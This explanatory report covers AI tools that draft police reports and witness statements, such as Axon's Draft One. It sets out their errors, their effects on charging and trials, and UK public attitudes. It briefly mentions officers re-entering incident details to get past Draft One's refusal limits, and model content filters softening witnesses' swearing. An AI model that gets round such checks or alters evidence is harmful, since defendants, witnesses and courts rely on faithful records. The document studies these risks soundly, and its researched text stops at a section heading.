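# AI-generated summaries in policing: the human oversight, transparency and accountability the public asks for

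## What are AI-generated summaries in policing?

In policing, an AI-generated summary is a text that a computer program writes from police material, such as the audio from an officer's camera, a recorded interview or a case file. The term covers short digests for colleagues as well as drafts of police reports and witness statements, which can end up in front of a judge. Police in the United States mostly use the technology to draft incident reports, while forces in England and Wales have tried it on a wider range of paperwork, including witness statements.

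Large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, produce these texts. They are AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text and then generate new text in reply to an instruction, or "prompt". The model estimates how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far, and uses those estimates to build its answer. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, expect most police tools to run on general commercial models of this kind, since few developers retrain a model for police work. For example, a manager at Axon, the American maker of Tasers and body cameras, told reporters that the company's report-writing tool used the same technology as ChatGPT with the "creativity dial" turned down so that the model would embellish less (Fortune, 2024).

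### From a recording to a filed report

Axon's tool is called Draft One, and the *Draft One User Guide* (2026) sets out each step an officer takes. Suppose an officer answers a call from a shop, where the manager says a man walked out with a jacket. The man has gone, and the officer arrests nobody. A camera on the officer's chest records the conversation.

When the officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio, and speech-recognition software turns it into a transcript. This software is a separate AI system from the language model and makes its own mistakes. It can transcribe garbled speech incorrectly, and the ACLU (2024), a US civil-liberties organisation, warns that it sometimes inserts made-up text.

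The officer can open Draft One five minutes after the recording ends and select the file. The officer enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether there was an arrest, then picks a length from about 200 to 800 words. The software suggests details that the transcript seems to lack, and the officer can type or dictate extra notes. These choices replace the prompt that a person would write for an ordinary chatbot.

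The language model then produces a first draft, which no human has edited yet. By default it is in the first person, as if the officer had written it ("I spoke to the manager"). Where the recording lacks something the report needs, the draft has a bracketed gap for the officer to fill, and the software does not accept a report that still contains a gap.

Two kinds of error matter most at this point. A hallucination is content that nothing in the source material supports, such as a statement that the man ran from the shop when nobody on the recording mentioned running. An omission is relevant content that the draft leaves out, such as an admission by the manager that she never saw the man's face. The gaps in brackets do not help with either error, because they mark only what the software has detected as missing.

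Human review, in which a person reads, corrects and approves the text, is meant to catch such errors. Draft One shows the transcript and the recording next to the draft for this purpose. The known weakness of human review is automation bias, the tendency to accept an output because a machine produced it. Axon offers police departments two optional settings to discourage careless approval. One inserts absurd sentences in the draft, such as the manual's example about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer deletes them. The other asks the officer to change a minimum share of the words, between 10 and 40 per cent, and a department can make this a requirement or just a reminder.

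To finish the report, the officer types their name under a declaration. By default, the officer declares that they have reviewed the report in detail, believe it to be "an accurate representation of my recollection" and will testify to its accuracy if needed. The officer then copies the text into the department's records system or, if the department uses Axon's records software, submits it to a supervisor.

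The shop theft is a deliberately minor case. By default, Axon's Draft One will not write a report about a felony, the more serious class of American crime, or about any incident that led to an arrest. Departments can lift both limits. The limits also depend on the incident details the officer enters, and Axon's logs let a department see when someone was refused a report, changed those details and tried again.

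### What an audio-only tool cannot know

Draft One works from sound. According to the manual, a draft cannot include anything that nobody said aloud, unless the officer adds it. If the shop manager points silently at a broken security tag, the tag is not in the transcript. The same is true of the smell of alcohol on someone's breath, a bruise, or the distance between two people in an argument.

Axon therefore advises officers to describe aloud what they see, explain their decisions as they go, repeat back what members of the public tell them, and translate when someone speaks another language. The City of Boulder in Colorado, whose police use Draft One, tells residents that the quality of a draft often depends on the quality of the audio. This gives officers a reason to talk more during the incident itself, since an officer who works quietly will get a less detailed draft. The finished report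 combines that draft with whatever the officer adds afterwards from memory.

Language is another limit, but its extent is unclear. Axon's May 2026 manual lists English as the only language Draft One supports, while an Axon product card advertises that the tool can process mixed English and Spanish.

In January 2025 the US Justice Department's COPS Office, which supports local policing, said of such tools in general that they did not analyse video images. That is no longer true of every product. Abel analyses both the sound and the images from body cameras, according to A&E Crime + Investigation. Carahsoft's *Code Four Solutions for the Public Sector*, a reseller's catalogue page, describes a tool that drafts reports from camera footage, transcripts and other information about the case. Motorola's Narrative Assist compares the camera's audio with the emergency call, radio traffic and dispatch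 records, which Motorola Solutions' *Responder Assist Suite* presents as an advantage over tools that rely on a single source. The Carahsoft and Motorola descriptions are sales material, so they show what information the software uses but give little evidence of how well it interprets a scene.

### Who reads the result

The same software can produce texts with very different consequences, and these texts are easiest to tell apart by who will read them.

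Another officer uses a case handover to see what colleagues have done and what remains. That officer has the full file and can check the original when something looks odd. An error in the handover may waste time or misdirect an inquiry, but the officer has a fair chance of noticing it.

An intelligence summary condenses one or more reports for officers who are deciding whether to open an investigation or how to proceed with an existing one. These officers often want a summary because they don't have time to read the underlying documents. Omissions are the greater worry because readers are unlikely to look for information they don't know is missing. Calder and colleagues give the example of a case that stalls at this stage because someone missed or misread a piece of information.

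A case summary for a charging decision goes to the police officer or prosecutor who decides whether to formally accuse a suspect of a crime. This reader was not at the scene and looks for the offence's "points to prove", the elements that the prosecution must establish. A summary that wrongly shows one of these elements as met can change the decision.

Witness statements and police reports can go further than other summaries, reaching defence lawyers and the court. An American police report is the officer's own account, so the officer reviewing the draft can check it against memory. In England and Wales, police record a witness's evidence on a form called the MG11, which a language model can draft from an interview transcript. That statement is the witness's account, and the witness may have to defend its wording in court, but the person correcting the draft may be an officer who did not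 see the event.

### What prosecutors, defence lawyers and courts do with the documents

In England and Wales, police make the charging decision for less serious offences and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the national prosecuting body, makes it for more serious ones. According to Calder and colleagues, a CPS prosecutor applies two tests. The evidence that a court could admit and rely on must make a conviction a realistic prospect, and a prosecution must be in the public interest. The prosecutor judges the evidence largely from documents that the police supply.

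If the prosecutor goes ahead, an adult defendant's case starts in a magistrates' court, where more than 90 per cent of criminal cases also end. There is no jury, so a district judge or lay magistrates decide both whether evidence is admissible and whether the defendant is guilty. If they exclude a faulty statement, they must then try to disregard what they have read. The most serious cases go to the Crown Court, where the judge can rule on admissibility while the jury is out of the room. In either court, the defence can use inaccuracies in a statement to attack the witness's credibility, so an error that the police introduced can discredit an honest witness.

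A document can matter at sentencing even when nobody disputes guilt. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes the case of Jerome Gibson, who pleaded guilty in England to wounding-type and other offences and was sentenced to 44 months in prison. At his sentencing, the prosecution relied on a victim personal statement, in which a victim describes how the crime has affected them. A police officer had produced it by giving the transcript of the victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, and asking for a text that would achieve "the highest sentence". The Court of Appeal examined this method in September 2026, when Gibson sought to challenge his sentence.

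American police reports matter more before trial than during it. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, explain that prosecutors use them to choose charges and both sides use them to bargain over pleas. Nearly all criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, so in many cases no witness testifies in court and the report is the main account anyone consults. When a case does reach trial, often months or years later, officers typically reread their reports to recall the details. Defence lawyers can compare an officer's testimony with the report and question the officer about any difference. That comparison assumes the report records what the officer remembered at the time, which is less certain when software wrote the first draft.

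People outside the criminal courts also read the reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* lists insurers working out liability, investigators looking into police misconduct, and officials who compile crime statistics.

### How widely police use the tools

Nobody publishes an official count of the US police departments that use these tools. In August 2024, four months after Draft One's launch, Axon would not say how many departments used it. By September 2026 Axon claimed about 600 departments and about 600,000 reports, according to *AI Writes the Police Report* (2026), a post on the SmarterArticles blog that relays the company's figures. Fradella and White, writing in December 2026, similarly put the number of departments in the hundreds. Axon's totals average roughly a thousand reports per department over nearly two and a half years, which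 suggests that many departments joined recently or use the tool for only part of their work.

Axon also says in its annual report for 2025 that more than 500 agencies "went live" on Axon Assistant, a voice assistant built into the body camera. This figure, which is easily confused with the first, doesn't measure report-writing alone, because Axon says the assistant also translates conversations and answers questions about policy.

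Local reporting also shows the practice spreading but far from universal. KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes its use by a small but growing number of departments in Michigan. In Warren, one of the Michigan cities to pilot Draft One, officers had to write as little as a tenth of some narratives themselves. News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026) found that officers in several New Jersey towns now rely on AI for incident reports too. Besides Abel, Code Four and Motorola, Axon competes with Truleo and Policereports.ai, which were both already selling similar products in 2024.

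*Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025) is the best available source for those countries, though it counts AI tools rather than their users. It draws on public records and interviews with police officers, lawyers, suppliers and regulators, and lists 58 tools across the justice system, from facial recognition to the prediction of reoffending. About a quarter, or some 15 tools, generate content. Thirteen of those have a use in investigations, where police forces have tried them on tasks such as drafting witness statements, summarising documents and suggesting interview questions. Only one generative tool appeared at the charging stage, and it was being trialled.

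Forces or other bodies had put a third of the 58 tools into regular use and had trialled 38 per cent. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers spoke to officers from only seven of the 43 territorial forces in England and Wales and say there may be many tools they do not know about. The count also excludes Scotland and Northern Ireland, which have separate justice systems, and the kind of use seen in Gibson's case, where an officer used a general office assistant.

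Since that survey, official policy has both promoted and restricted police use of AI. In June 2026 the UK launched PoliceAI, a national centre meant to speed up investigations and automate paperwork (IBTimes UK, *PoliceAI*, 2026). Days earlier, IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) reported that forces in England and Wales were to stop using AI to prepare statements for court because of doubts about accuracy. Thorne (2026) describes the order in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* as a pause on some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, not a general ban.

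## How do the summaries go wrong, and what can an error do to a case?

The accuracy concerns behind the June 2026 pause go beyond invented facts. Three months earlier, Calder and colleagues published what they call the first systematic study of how language models could affect the progress of a criminal case. They listed 15 tasks that police in England and Wales might give to a language model within about five years, from summarising intelligence reports to drafting the case summary that goes to a prosecutor. They identified 17 risks, in four groups, and gave 42 examples of how these could affect a case.

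| Group | Risks | What can go wrong | Possible effect on a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 7 | The text is incomplete, wrong, outdated, badly phrased or biased, misreads dialect, or leaves drafts behind that someone must account for | An invented detail makes a weak case look strong |
| Inputs | 3 | The instruction skews the result, someone manipulates the model, or confidential material leaks | A court asks whether a statement gives the witness's version or the officer's |
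| Evaluation | 2 | Nobody agrees what a correct summary is, or how to test for one | People who were in the same interview disagree about whether the summary is right |
| Systems engineering | 5 | The tool is unreliable, its settings are unrecorded, its supplier has closed, one tool feeds errors to another, or no expert can explain it | Police cannot show which version of the software wrote a statement |

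The Gibson case belongs mainly in the second row because the problem began with the officer's instruction to Copilot, regardless of how well the model followed it.

Most of the 42 examples are hypothetical, and the study does not estimate how often any of them happens. It is useful because it traces each risk to a later decision in the case. An error can cause a case to be wrongly pursued or wrongly dropped.

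### Additions, omissions and mistakes

An AI tool being trialled in Hertfordshire added a description of a woman's height and hair that nobody in the interview had given, an error known as a hallucination. An added detail can lead police or prosecutors to charge someone on thin evidence, or it can damage a good case by giving the defence a reason to doubt the witness. Even if the witness signs a corrected statement, the defence may later see the draft and suggest that the witness changed their story.

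Calder and colleagues point out that finding an addition or an omission depends partly on what the people in the interview remember. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) raises the same problem with transcripts, because an officer will not remember a whole conversation and comparing the text with the audio takes a long time. A missing detail might have cleared a suspect or supported a more serious charge.

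People leave things out too, so the fair comparison is with what would have happened without the software. Calder and colleagues give the example of searching a huge volume of video for a person on a bicycle. The software may miss some of the relevant frames, but if officers could never have watched all the footage in time, finding a few is still a gain. A witness statement is different, since an officer could have written it without AI.

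Some omissions come from features that developers added on purpose. Commercial language models have safeguards against offensive language, and these may remove a witness's swearing or soften it in translation. This matters in a criminal case, where the exact words can help to prove an assault, and what an officer said while arresting someone can matter if the person is charged with resisting a constable.

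Other mistakes start before the language model receives any text. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, tested a version of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech-recognition software, on 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester with regional accents. Recording conditions were good, with each man speaking into his own microphone in a quiet room, and the researchers used only extracts with one speaker. Errors still made up about 10 per cent of the transcripts. "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that", and in one place the software skipped eleven seconds of speech, or about 50 words. The software also supplied words for 57 of the 69 passages that the researchers could not make out themselves.

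Police recordings are often much worse than this. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025), a preliminary test on body-camera footage, found that Whisper did well in routine traffic stops but was less accurate in chaotic scenes, where it repeated phrases or missed key details. Those scenes are more likely to involve force or an arrest, so transcripts may be least reliable in the cases where accuracy matters most.

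A transcript can get the words right but attribute them to the wrong person. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested how well AI systems could label each utterance in 27 publicly released British body-camera recordings as coming from an officer, a member of the public or someone else. The best system, which the researchers built, failed to label 27.7 per cent of utterances correctly, and the worst failed on 47.6 per cent. These are not error rates for everyday police work, because police have not used the researchers' system and most of the recordings came from news outlets, which favour dramatic incidents. The results do show how a bystander's threat could be attributed to a suspect.

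### Tone, dialect and emphasis

Language models tend to produce smooth, standard prose, and witnesses often don't speak that way. A statement may keep every fact but lose the fear or anger in a victim's voice. Calder and colleagues warn that if the software turns two officers' separate accounts of an incident into nearly identical text, the defence can suggest that the officers colluded.

Dialect causes errors of meaning as well as style. Software that has not learned a local word for a drug, or a nickname for a dealer, may leave it out or replace it with something harmless. In the recordings from Bradford and Leicester, the software got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and turned "Gurmukhi", a script for writing Punjabi, into "good monkey". The ACLU's white paper *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) cites studies in which speech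 recognition performed much worse on Black American dialects. Calder and colleagues say the software may also misrepresent children, people with learning difficulties and people speaking English as a second language.

A summary can also get a speaker's meaning wrong even when the model transcribes every word correctly. EFF, a US digital-rights organisation, warns that software could take a metaphor literally. Someone who tells an officer "I could have killed him" usually means they were annoyed, but a summary might present the remark as a statement about violence.

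Bias in emphasis is the hardest of these faults to prove, because every sentence in a biased summary can be true. Calder and colleagues cite research on care records in which the emphasis of AI-generated summaries differed with the person's gender. They also fear that models will reproduce victim-blaming language from their training data or from officers' own statements. Suppose a woman describes an assault by her partner and mentions that she had drunk two glasses of wine. A summary that opens with the wine could make a prosecutor think less of her as a witness, even though an officer checking each fact would find nothing to correct.

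### One changed word, from interview to trial

A single changed word can make a witness statement wrong, as in this invented case from England. Two neighbours argue over a parking space. In a recorded interview, one of them tells an officer, "He stepped towards me, shouting about the car, and I went inside." The software's draft of her witness statement changes "stepped" to "lunged". She was frightened at the time and the sentence sounds right to her, so she signs it.

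In English law, a person can commit an assault without touching anyone, by intentionally or recklessly making someone expect immediate unlawful force. A step forward during an argument may show only that the man was angry, while a lunge suggests that he was about to grab or hit her. A summary that changes the step to a lunge therefore supplies evidence for an element of the offence that the interview had left in doubt.

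The police can make the charging decision themselves, because any charge would be for a minor assault. The officer who decides was not at the interview and works from a case summary. Another tool drafted that summary from the statement, and it repeats that the man "lunged". Nobody was hurt and there is no other witness, so the decision depends largely on that word. The officer charges him, but with an accurate statement the police would probably have taken no further action.

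The man's solicitor sees the same statement and may advise him that the case against him is strong. If he pleads guilty, nobody questions the neighbour in court, and the prosecution can rely on the faulty summary when the magistrates decide his sentence. Calder and colleagues cite official figures for spring 2025 showing that 73 per cent of cases in the magistrates' courts and 61 per cent in the Crown Court ended in a guilty plea.

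If he pleads not guilty, the neighbour testifies that he stepped towards her. The defence lawyer hands her the signed statement and asks why her story has changed. The court may well acquit him. That would be fair on these facts, but the court may do it because it has decided that an honest woman is unreliable.

The same mistake could also ruin a strong case. Suppose the man had raised his fist and threatened to break her jaw, and she had said so in the interview. The prosecution would not need the lunge, but the defence could play the recording, show that she never used the word, and ask how much of the rest of the statement came from her. If the software had instead turned a real lunge into a step, the police might never have charged him.

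In the United States, a wrong word could affect the case even sooner. Ferguson (2025) explains in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that judges also use the police report when deciding whether to hold someone before trial. He is most concerned about minor cases, where little further investigation takes place that could correct an error.

### Obvious errors and plausible ones

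In December 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, found that an AI-generated report said one of their officers had turned into a frog. In FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, a sergeant explained that the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background and the software had treated its soundtrack as part of the incident. The department was testing both Code Four and Axon's Draft One, and FOX 13 did not make clear which one made the error. When officers staged a traffic stop to try the software again, the report was fairly normal but still needed corrections. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) brought the story national attention in January.

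The frog error probably did little harm, since no prosecutor would believe it. The software's failure to distinguish the film from the people at the scene is more serious. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the same failure could have put a threat or a gun in the report, and a reader would have had no reason to doubt it.

Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* describes a September 2024 memo from a prosecutor in King County, Washington, about a Draft One report that wrongly placed an officer at a crime scene. The error would look plausible to someone who didn't know who was on duty, because officers attend crime scenes all the time. The prosecutor feared "devastating" consequences if an officer repeated such an error in testimony, and the office stopped accepting AI-assisted reports.

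Harrington and colleagues measured how many transcription errors are plausible by studying substitutions, in which the software replaces what someone said with something else. They found that 88.5 per cent of substitutions lost the original meaning. About half of all substitutions made no sense in context, so a careful reader might notice them. But 26.5 per cent, or roughly 16 in each five-minute recording, changed the meaning while still making sense and sounding similar to the real words. Many of these would not matter to a case, such as "I didn't know that" becoming "I don't know that". Even so, the researchers, who had extensive phonetic training, missed several errors when they first checked the transcripts.

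Systems that analyse video also produce plausible errors. Mustafa and Husain found that between 13.6 and 29.5 per cent of the events their four systems reported lacked adequate support in the recording. Another AI model judged whether the events were supported, and it agreed with human reviewers on 96 of the 100 events they checked. The researchers considered an invented act of aggression one of the worst errors for a suspect, and an invented use of force the worst for an officer.

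### Can a draft change what an officer remembers?

Stanley argues that the software can damage the officer's memory, which serves as a check on the software's errors. An officer's memory and a camera recording are separate sources of evidence. The officer may have noticed a smell, or a movement outside the frame, and can say whether someone seemed hostile or afraid. But memory changes easily when people receive new information about an event. If an officer reads a draft based on the recording before giving their own account, the draft may replace some of what they remember. The court then has the recording and a report derived from it, instead of two independent sources of evidence.

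Stanley also describes how a dishonest officer who searched someone without a good reason might find one in the draft, taken from background speech the officer didn't hear at the time.

Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*. They gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained false details, and then took memory tests. The false details impaired their memory and changed how they perceived the incident, especially among people who identified strongly with the police. However, they had only read about the incident. An officer who was there would have richer memories, which might be harder to displace.

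An experiment by Adams, Paterson and MacDougall (2020), in *Law and (rec)order*, comes closer to first-hand experience, though it did not involve AI. Ninety-seven students watched a theft in virtual reality while a simulated camera recorded the scene from chest height. A week later, some of them saw their own footage before finishing their statements. Their accounts were more complete and accurate than those of students who had not seen it, which is a good argument for letting officers check the recording. But these students also left out true details that they had seen and the camera had missed. Some had already written those details in a first statement and deleted them after watching the video.

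Two other studies are less informative. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), witnesses interviewed by a chatbot formed nearly three times as many false memories as those in a control condition, but the chatbot's questions were deliberately misleading, and a report-writing tool does not ask such questions. In *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), 28 people wrote statements about a robbery video with help from GPT. Those whose GPT had no special instructions judged the intruder more harshly than those whose GPT followed an eyewitness-interview protocol. Nobody wrote a statement without AI, so the study cannot show whether GPT made memories worse overall.

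Sources also disagree about whether the problem can be fixed. The ACLU later wrote that contamination of memory was "not even theoretically solvable". Spearing and colleagues tested two safeguards, asking people to look actively for errors and showing them the body-camera footage, and found both largely effective. The same team was more cautious in a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), which called the protection partial.

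These positions are partly compatible. The safeguards reduce the harm from false details in a draft, but they do not restore the officer's independence, which would be a problem even if the draft were perfectly accurate. Watching the footage may reduce that independence further, as it did for the students who deleted what their cameras had missed. Stanley's alternative is for officers to record a spoken account and let software transcribe it. If the police also keep that first account unchanged, they will still have a record of what the officer originally said after the officer sees the draft or the footage.

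### Why accuracy scores miss the worst errors

Suppliers and researchers usually rate speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaced, left out or added, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. Every error counts the same, as Harrington and colleagues show with the sentence "I was at home". The error rate is 25 per cent whether the software writes "I was home" or "I was not at home", although the second version could destroy an alibi.

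The word error rate also does not measure whether a system identifies the right speaker. In Mustafa and Husain's test, the system with the lowest word error rate, 5.7 per cent, mislabelled the speaker of 27.7 per cent of utterances.

Summaries need a different measure, because a good summary does not repeat its source word for word. Common scores such as ROUGE count how many words or phrases a summary shares with one a person wrote. Such scores can rank a serious error above a harmless rewording. In the parking dispute, the sentence with "lunged" could lead to the man's conviction, yet it shares 11 of its 12 words (92 per cent) with what the neighbour said. A harmless rewording, "He took a step towards me and shouted about the car, so I went in", contains only nine of her 12 words (75 per cent).

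Newer scores such as BERTScore use a language model to compare meanings, so they penalise harmless rewording less. But they still measure similarity, and two very similar sentences can have opposite consequences. Some evidence comes from medicine, where Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, asked two clinicians to rate how far 298 transcription errors would change their understanding of a patient's condition. None of the standard scores tracked those ratings reliably, though scores that compare meanings did best and those that count shared phrases did worst.

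As a possible solution, Ellis and colleagues also refined the instructions for a language model until it could rate the errors itself. It matched the clinicians' agreed ratings in 90 per cent of 50 test cases. But the clinicians first had to settle what counted as serious, and they had initially agreed on only 79 per cent of the examples.

*Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, by Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, reports on a British workshop where police, officials, academics and companies discussed how to test these tools. One participant observed that a transcript could be 95 per cent accurate and the remaining 5 per cent could still be "the difference between a confession and something innocuous". The researchers recommend giving more weight to errors that could do serious harm. They also want summaries to describe actions without judging them, for example by saying that a suspect "walked"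 into a room, not that the suspect walked in "suspiciously".

Weighting errors by harm still assumes that someone can recognise a correct summary, but the workshop found that officers may disagree about what an ideal one contains. A tester can use a recording to check whether each sentence is supported, but not to decide which facts the summary should have included or put first.

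## What does the public accept, and on what conditions?

Surveys seldom ask the public about errors like these. Few mention summaries, and most ask about police use of AI in general, which could mean anything from facial recognition to routine administration.

CENTRIC's *Citizen Consultation on the Police Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the broadest picture of British opinion. CENTRIC, a security research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, surveyed 10,114 people aged 14 and over across all four UK nations between April and June 2025. It found that 61.3 per cent supported police use of AI, 19.1 per cent opposed it and 19.6 per cent were neutral.

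While 54.9 per cent of respondents trusted the police to use AI to support their own decisions, only 36.0 per cent trusted AI to make policing decisions alone. AI-generated summaries formally count as support, since a person reads the summary and then acts. But a prosecutor who reads only the summary depends on what the software included, so the software has already shaped the decision.

People worried most that police would "pass the blame to AI if something goes wrong". Errors and biases that hurt particular groups came next, and people were less concerned about their own privacy offline or about errors affecting themselves. Biometric Update's column *Should police AI have discretion?*, published during a public survey that included the blame question, warned that a strong response might reflect attitudes to the police generally as much as misgivings about the technology. That is plausible,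 and if it's true, more accurate software would do little to remove the worry.

Most respondents (75.5 per cent) wanted AI systems to go through a mandatory accountability process before police deploy them, and fewer than 20 per cent thought there was enough accountability now. The first figure is easy to overrate because the question did not mention cost or delay, and few people would object to a term as vague as "accountability process", which could mean an independent audit or a form completed at headquarters.

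The sample has limits too. CENTRIC recruited through a commercial online panel, and its public report describes no weighting to match the population. Only 3.5 per cent of respondents were over 75. Black respondents made up 9.8 per cent and Asian respondents 5.2 per cent. Those proportions are roughly reversed in a smaller study of carers, discussed below, which matched its overall ethnic mix to the UK's. With 10,000 answers the random error is tiny, but a large sample does not correct for differences between people who join a panel and the wider public.

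### The scenario about charging decisions

CENTRIC also described 32 specific uses of AI and asked about each. In Scenario 1, a local police force uses an AI tool to review evidence automatically and summarise the case file, and solicitors use the summary to decide whether to charge someone with a crime. This is the closest any large British survey has come to the subject of AI-generated summaries.

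According to CENTRIC, 63.7 per cent of people expected strong independent oversight when police use AI to "automatically review evidence". This almost certainly refers to scenario 1, the only one that fits that description. It is the highest oversight figure CENTRIC quotes, just above the 62.1 per cent for software that identifies AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The lowest is 36.7 per cent, for software that buys police uniforms.

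The wording may have pushed the figure up. Scenario 1 first describes officers traditionally doing this work by hand, and then a machine doing it "automatically". It mentions no human review, so some respondents probably assumed that nobody would check the summary before a lawyer used it. CENTRIC itself lists the scenario among those in which AI makes its own decisions, although the solicitors make the charging decision. The word "solicitors" may also have made some respondents think of lawyers in private practice instead of the police or the CPS.

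On the other hand, the scenario does not mention errors. Someone who had read that an AI summary could change "stepped" to "lunged" in a witness statement might want more oversight than someone who assumed the summary would be accurate. CENTRIC used only one version of the scenario, so its data cannot separate these effects.

Of the 32 specific uses of police AI, the most widely accepted was finding people who sexually exploit children, at 62.4 per cent, and the least accepted was letting AI answer 999 emergency calls, at 27.4 per cent. Even the most popular use had only about as much support as police AI in general, which stood at 61.3 per cent. People who say they support police AI probably have the uses they like in mind, and the general figure works better as a rough ceiling for any particular tool than as an estimate of its support.

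### Why monitoring counted for more than explanation

CENTRIC asked people how much trust each of five measures would give them in police use of AI. Effective accountability ranked highest, with 40.0 per cent saying it would give them considerable or very high trust, followed by close monitoring at 38.5 per cent. These were the only two measures for which this group outnumbered those who said they would gain little or no trust.

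Forcing changes to a system after it has caused harm (33.4 per cent) and offering compensation and redress (33.3 per cent) did slightly worse. Explaining the AI and justifying its use came last, as 30.4 per cent thought this would give them considerable trust and 39.0 per cent thought it would give them little or none.

One reason may be that people have to take the police's word for an explanation, whereas monitoring lets someone check whether it is true. The result does not show that people are indifferent to openness, because CENTRIC combined explanation and justification in one item, and neither is the same as telling a witness that software drafted her statement.

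The CENTRIC survey measured which safeguards people thought would reassure them, and no safeguard was chosen by as many as half of respondents. People are not always good at predicting what would change their minds, and the survey did not test whether they trusted a force more after it introduced monitoring.

### What people say when they have time to discuss it

Discussion groups involve fewer people than large surveys but can show the reasons for their views. The Home Office and Sciencewise, a British programme that involves the public in science policy, funded a series of workshops in which 58 people heard from specialists and discussed police AI. According to Science and Technology in Policing's *AI in Policing Public Dialogue Publication*, participants were impressed by the technology's speed and thought it could reduce human error. They were far less comfortable when no human oversaw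 it, particularly where decisions were involved, and they expected police to review the output before acting on it.

The participants also thought some errors were inevitable, and they expected the police to manage them actively. This demand is more realistic than perfect accuracy. A force could not meet it just by buying a tool with a low error rate, because somebody would have to keep looking for the remaining errors.

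The same themes came up in London in June 2026, the month forces paused some uses of generative AI. For the Police Foundation's *Focus groups on policing and technology* (2026), 36 people in three groups discussed technology used by the Metropolitan Police. They generally assumed that police already used AI or soon would, and most supported using it to help search records and link evidence. They worried about bias and false confidence, and that officers might treat AI output as objective truth, especially under pressure.

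One participant wanted the police to appoint someone to review any evidence that AI had helped produce and "go through and check everything". Another was less sure this would be enough and asked, "Can the human be trusted?" Several participants valued the idea of an independent body that could review how police buy and use technology.

The London groups did want explanations. They complained that the police do not explain in plain language what their tools do. When discussing facial recognition, some wanted to hear about real cases because they did not trust statistics alone. Together with CENTRIC's results, this suggests that people see explanation as necessary but would not accept it in place of a check. ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, published an earlier and smaller dialogue after workshops with 40 people in September 2024. It covered policing alongside health, education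 and energy, and its participants also wanted robust security against cyber threats.

### A workshop that rated report summaries and transcription

None of these groups rated AI-generated summaries separately. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, by Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, describes a one-day workshop that came closer. Fifteen police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics considered 13 uses of AI, with an explicit focus on racial bias. About half of the 30 participants belonged to minority ethnic communities.

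The participants worked in six mixed groups, which the organisers reshuffled after the morning. For each use, a group received a sheet with a real example, the claimed benefits and the known risks. The group then rated the use on a worksheet as green (deploy with minimal checks), amber (deploy only in a specific context with rigorous checks) or red (do not deploy), and explained its choice. The researchers analysed 76 completed worksheets, though not every group reached or rated every use.

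| Use of AI | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying, analysing or summarising incident reports | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Transcribing or translating calls, statements and interviews | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Predicting who will reoffend | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The ratings become less favourable as the software gets closer to a decision about a person. A case summary for a charging decision falls between the first and third rows, because it is a summary meant to help someone decide whether a case goes ahead.

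The participants saw uses for report summaries, such as finding patterns across many reports or bringing a new officer up to date on a case. They doubted that the tools would save time if someone had to correct the results, and feared that busy officers might not check them at all. They also asked whether a force could fairly hold an officer responsible for text the officer had not written. Checking everything closely enough to answer for it could take up much of the time the tools are meant to save. Participants also objected that the software lacked cultural understanding and compassion, and that its mistakes could carry over into prosecutions.

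The groups had learned from the information sheet for this use that police reports may describe the same behaviour differently depending on the race of the people involved, and that a language model that exaggerates the tone of its source could amplify the difference. They wanted tests for hallucinations and for whether a reader could trace each statement to its source. Jorgensen and colleagues add that this testing would be a major effort and might quickly go out of date.

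Transcription divided participants more. The group that chose green relied on existing legal duties, data security and officer training. The group that chose red feared that software would misinterpret victims and witnesses, and that cultural misunderstandings would particularly harm Black people. Participants were more willing to accept transcription of recordings that would not become evidence, but considered it unacceptable for 999 calls or evidence in court. On that view, an officer could use a transcript to find a passage in a long interview, but the prosecution could not rely on the transcript at trial.

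The groups also wanted a person to verify each transcript, and wanted to know who would take responsibility for its accuracy. They thought victims and witnesses should know about the AI, consent to it, and be able to stop the process or go back.

These results come from very few worksheets, and only three groups rated report summaries. Each rating came from a mixed group, usually with a large share of police officers, so the worksheets do not show what the community representatives alone would have chosen. All groups also considered the uses in the same order, so fatigue or earlier discussions may have affected the later ratings.

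Most of the community representatives at the workshop came through networks around the Police Race Action Plan, a national programme to reduce racial disparities in policing in England and Wales, so the workshop was not a sample of the public. Jorgensen and colleagues acknowledge that this recruitment left out people who see working with the police as the wrong strategy altogether. They add that a police force or supplier would be misusing their work if it cited the workshop to justify buying a tool or to show that it had consulted communities.

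### Summaries written for social workers

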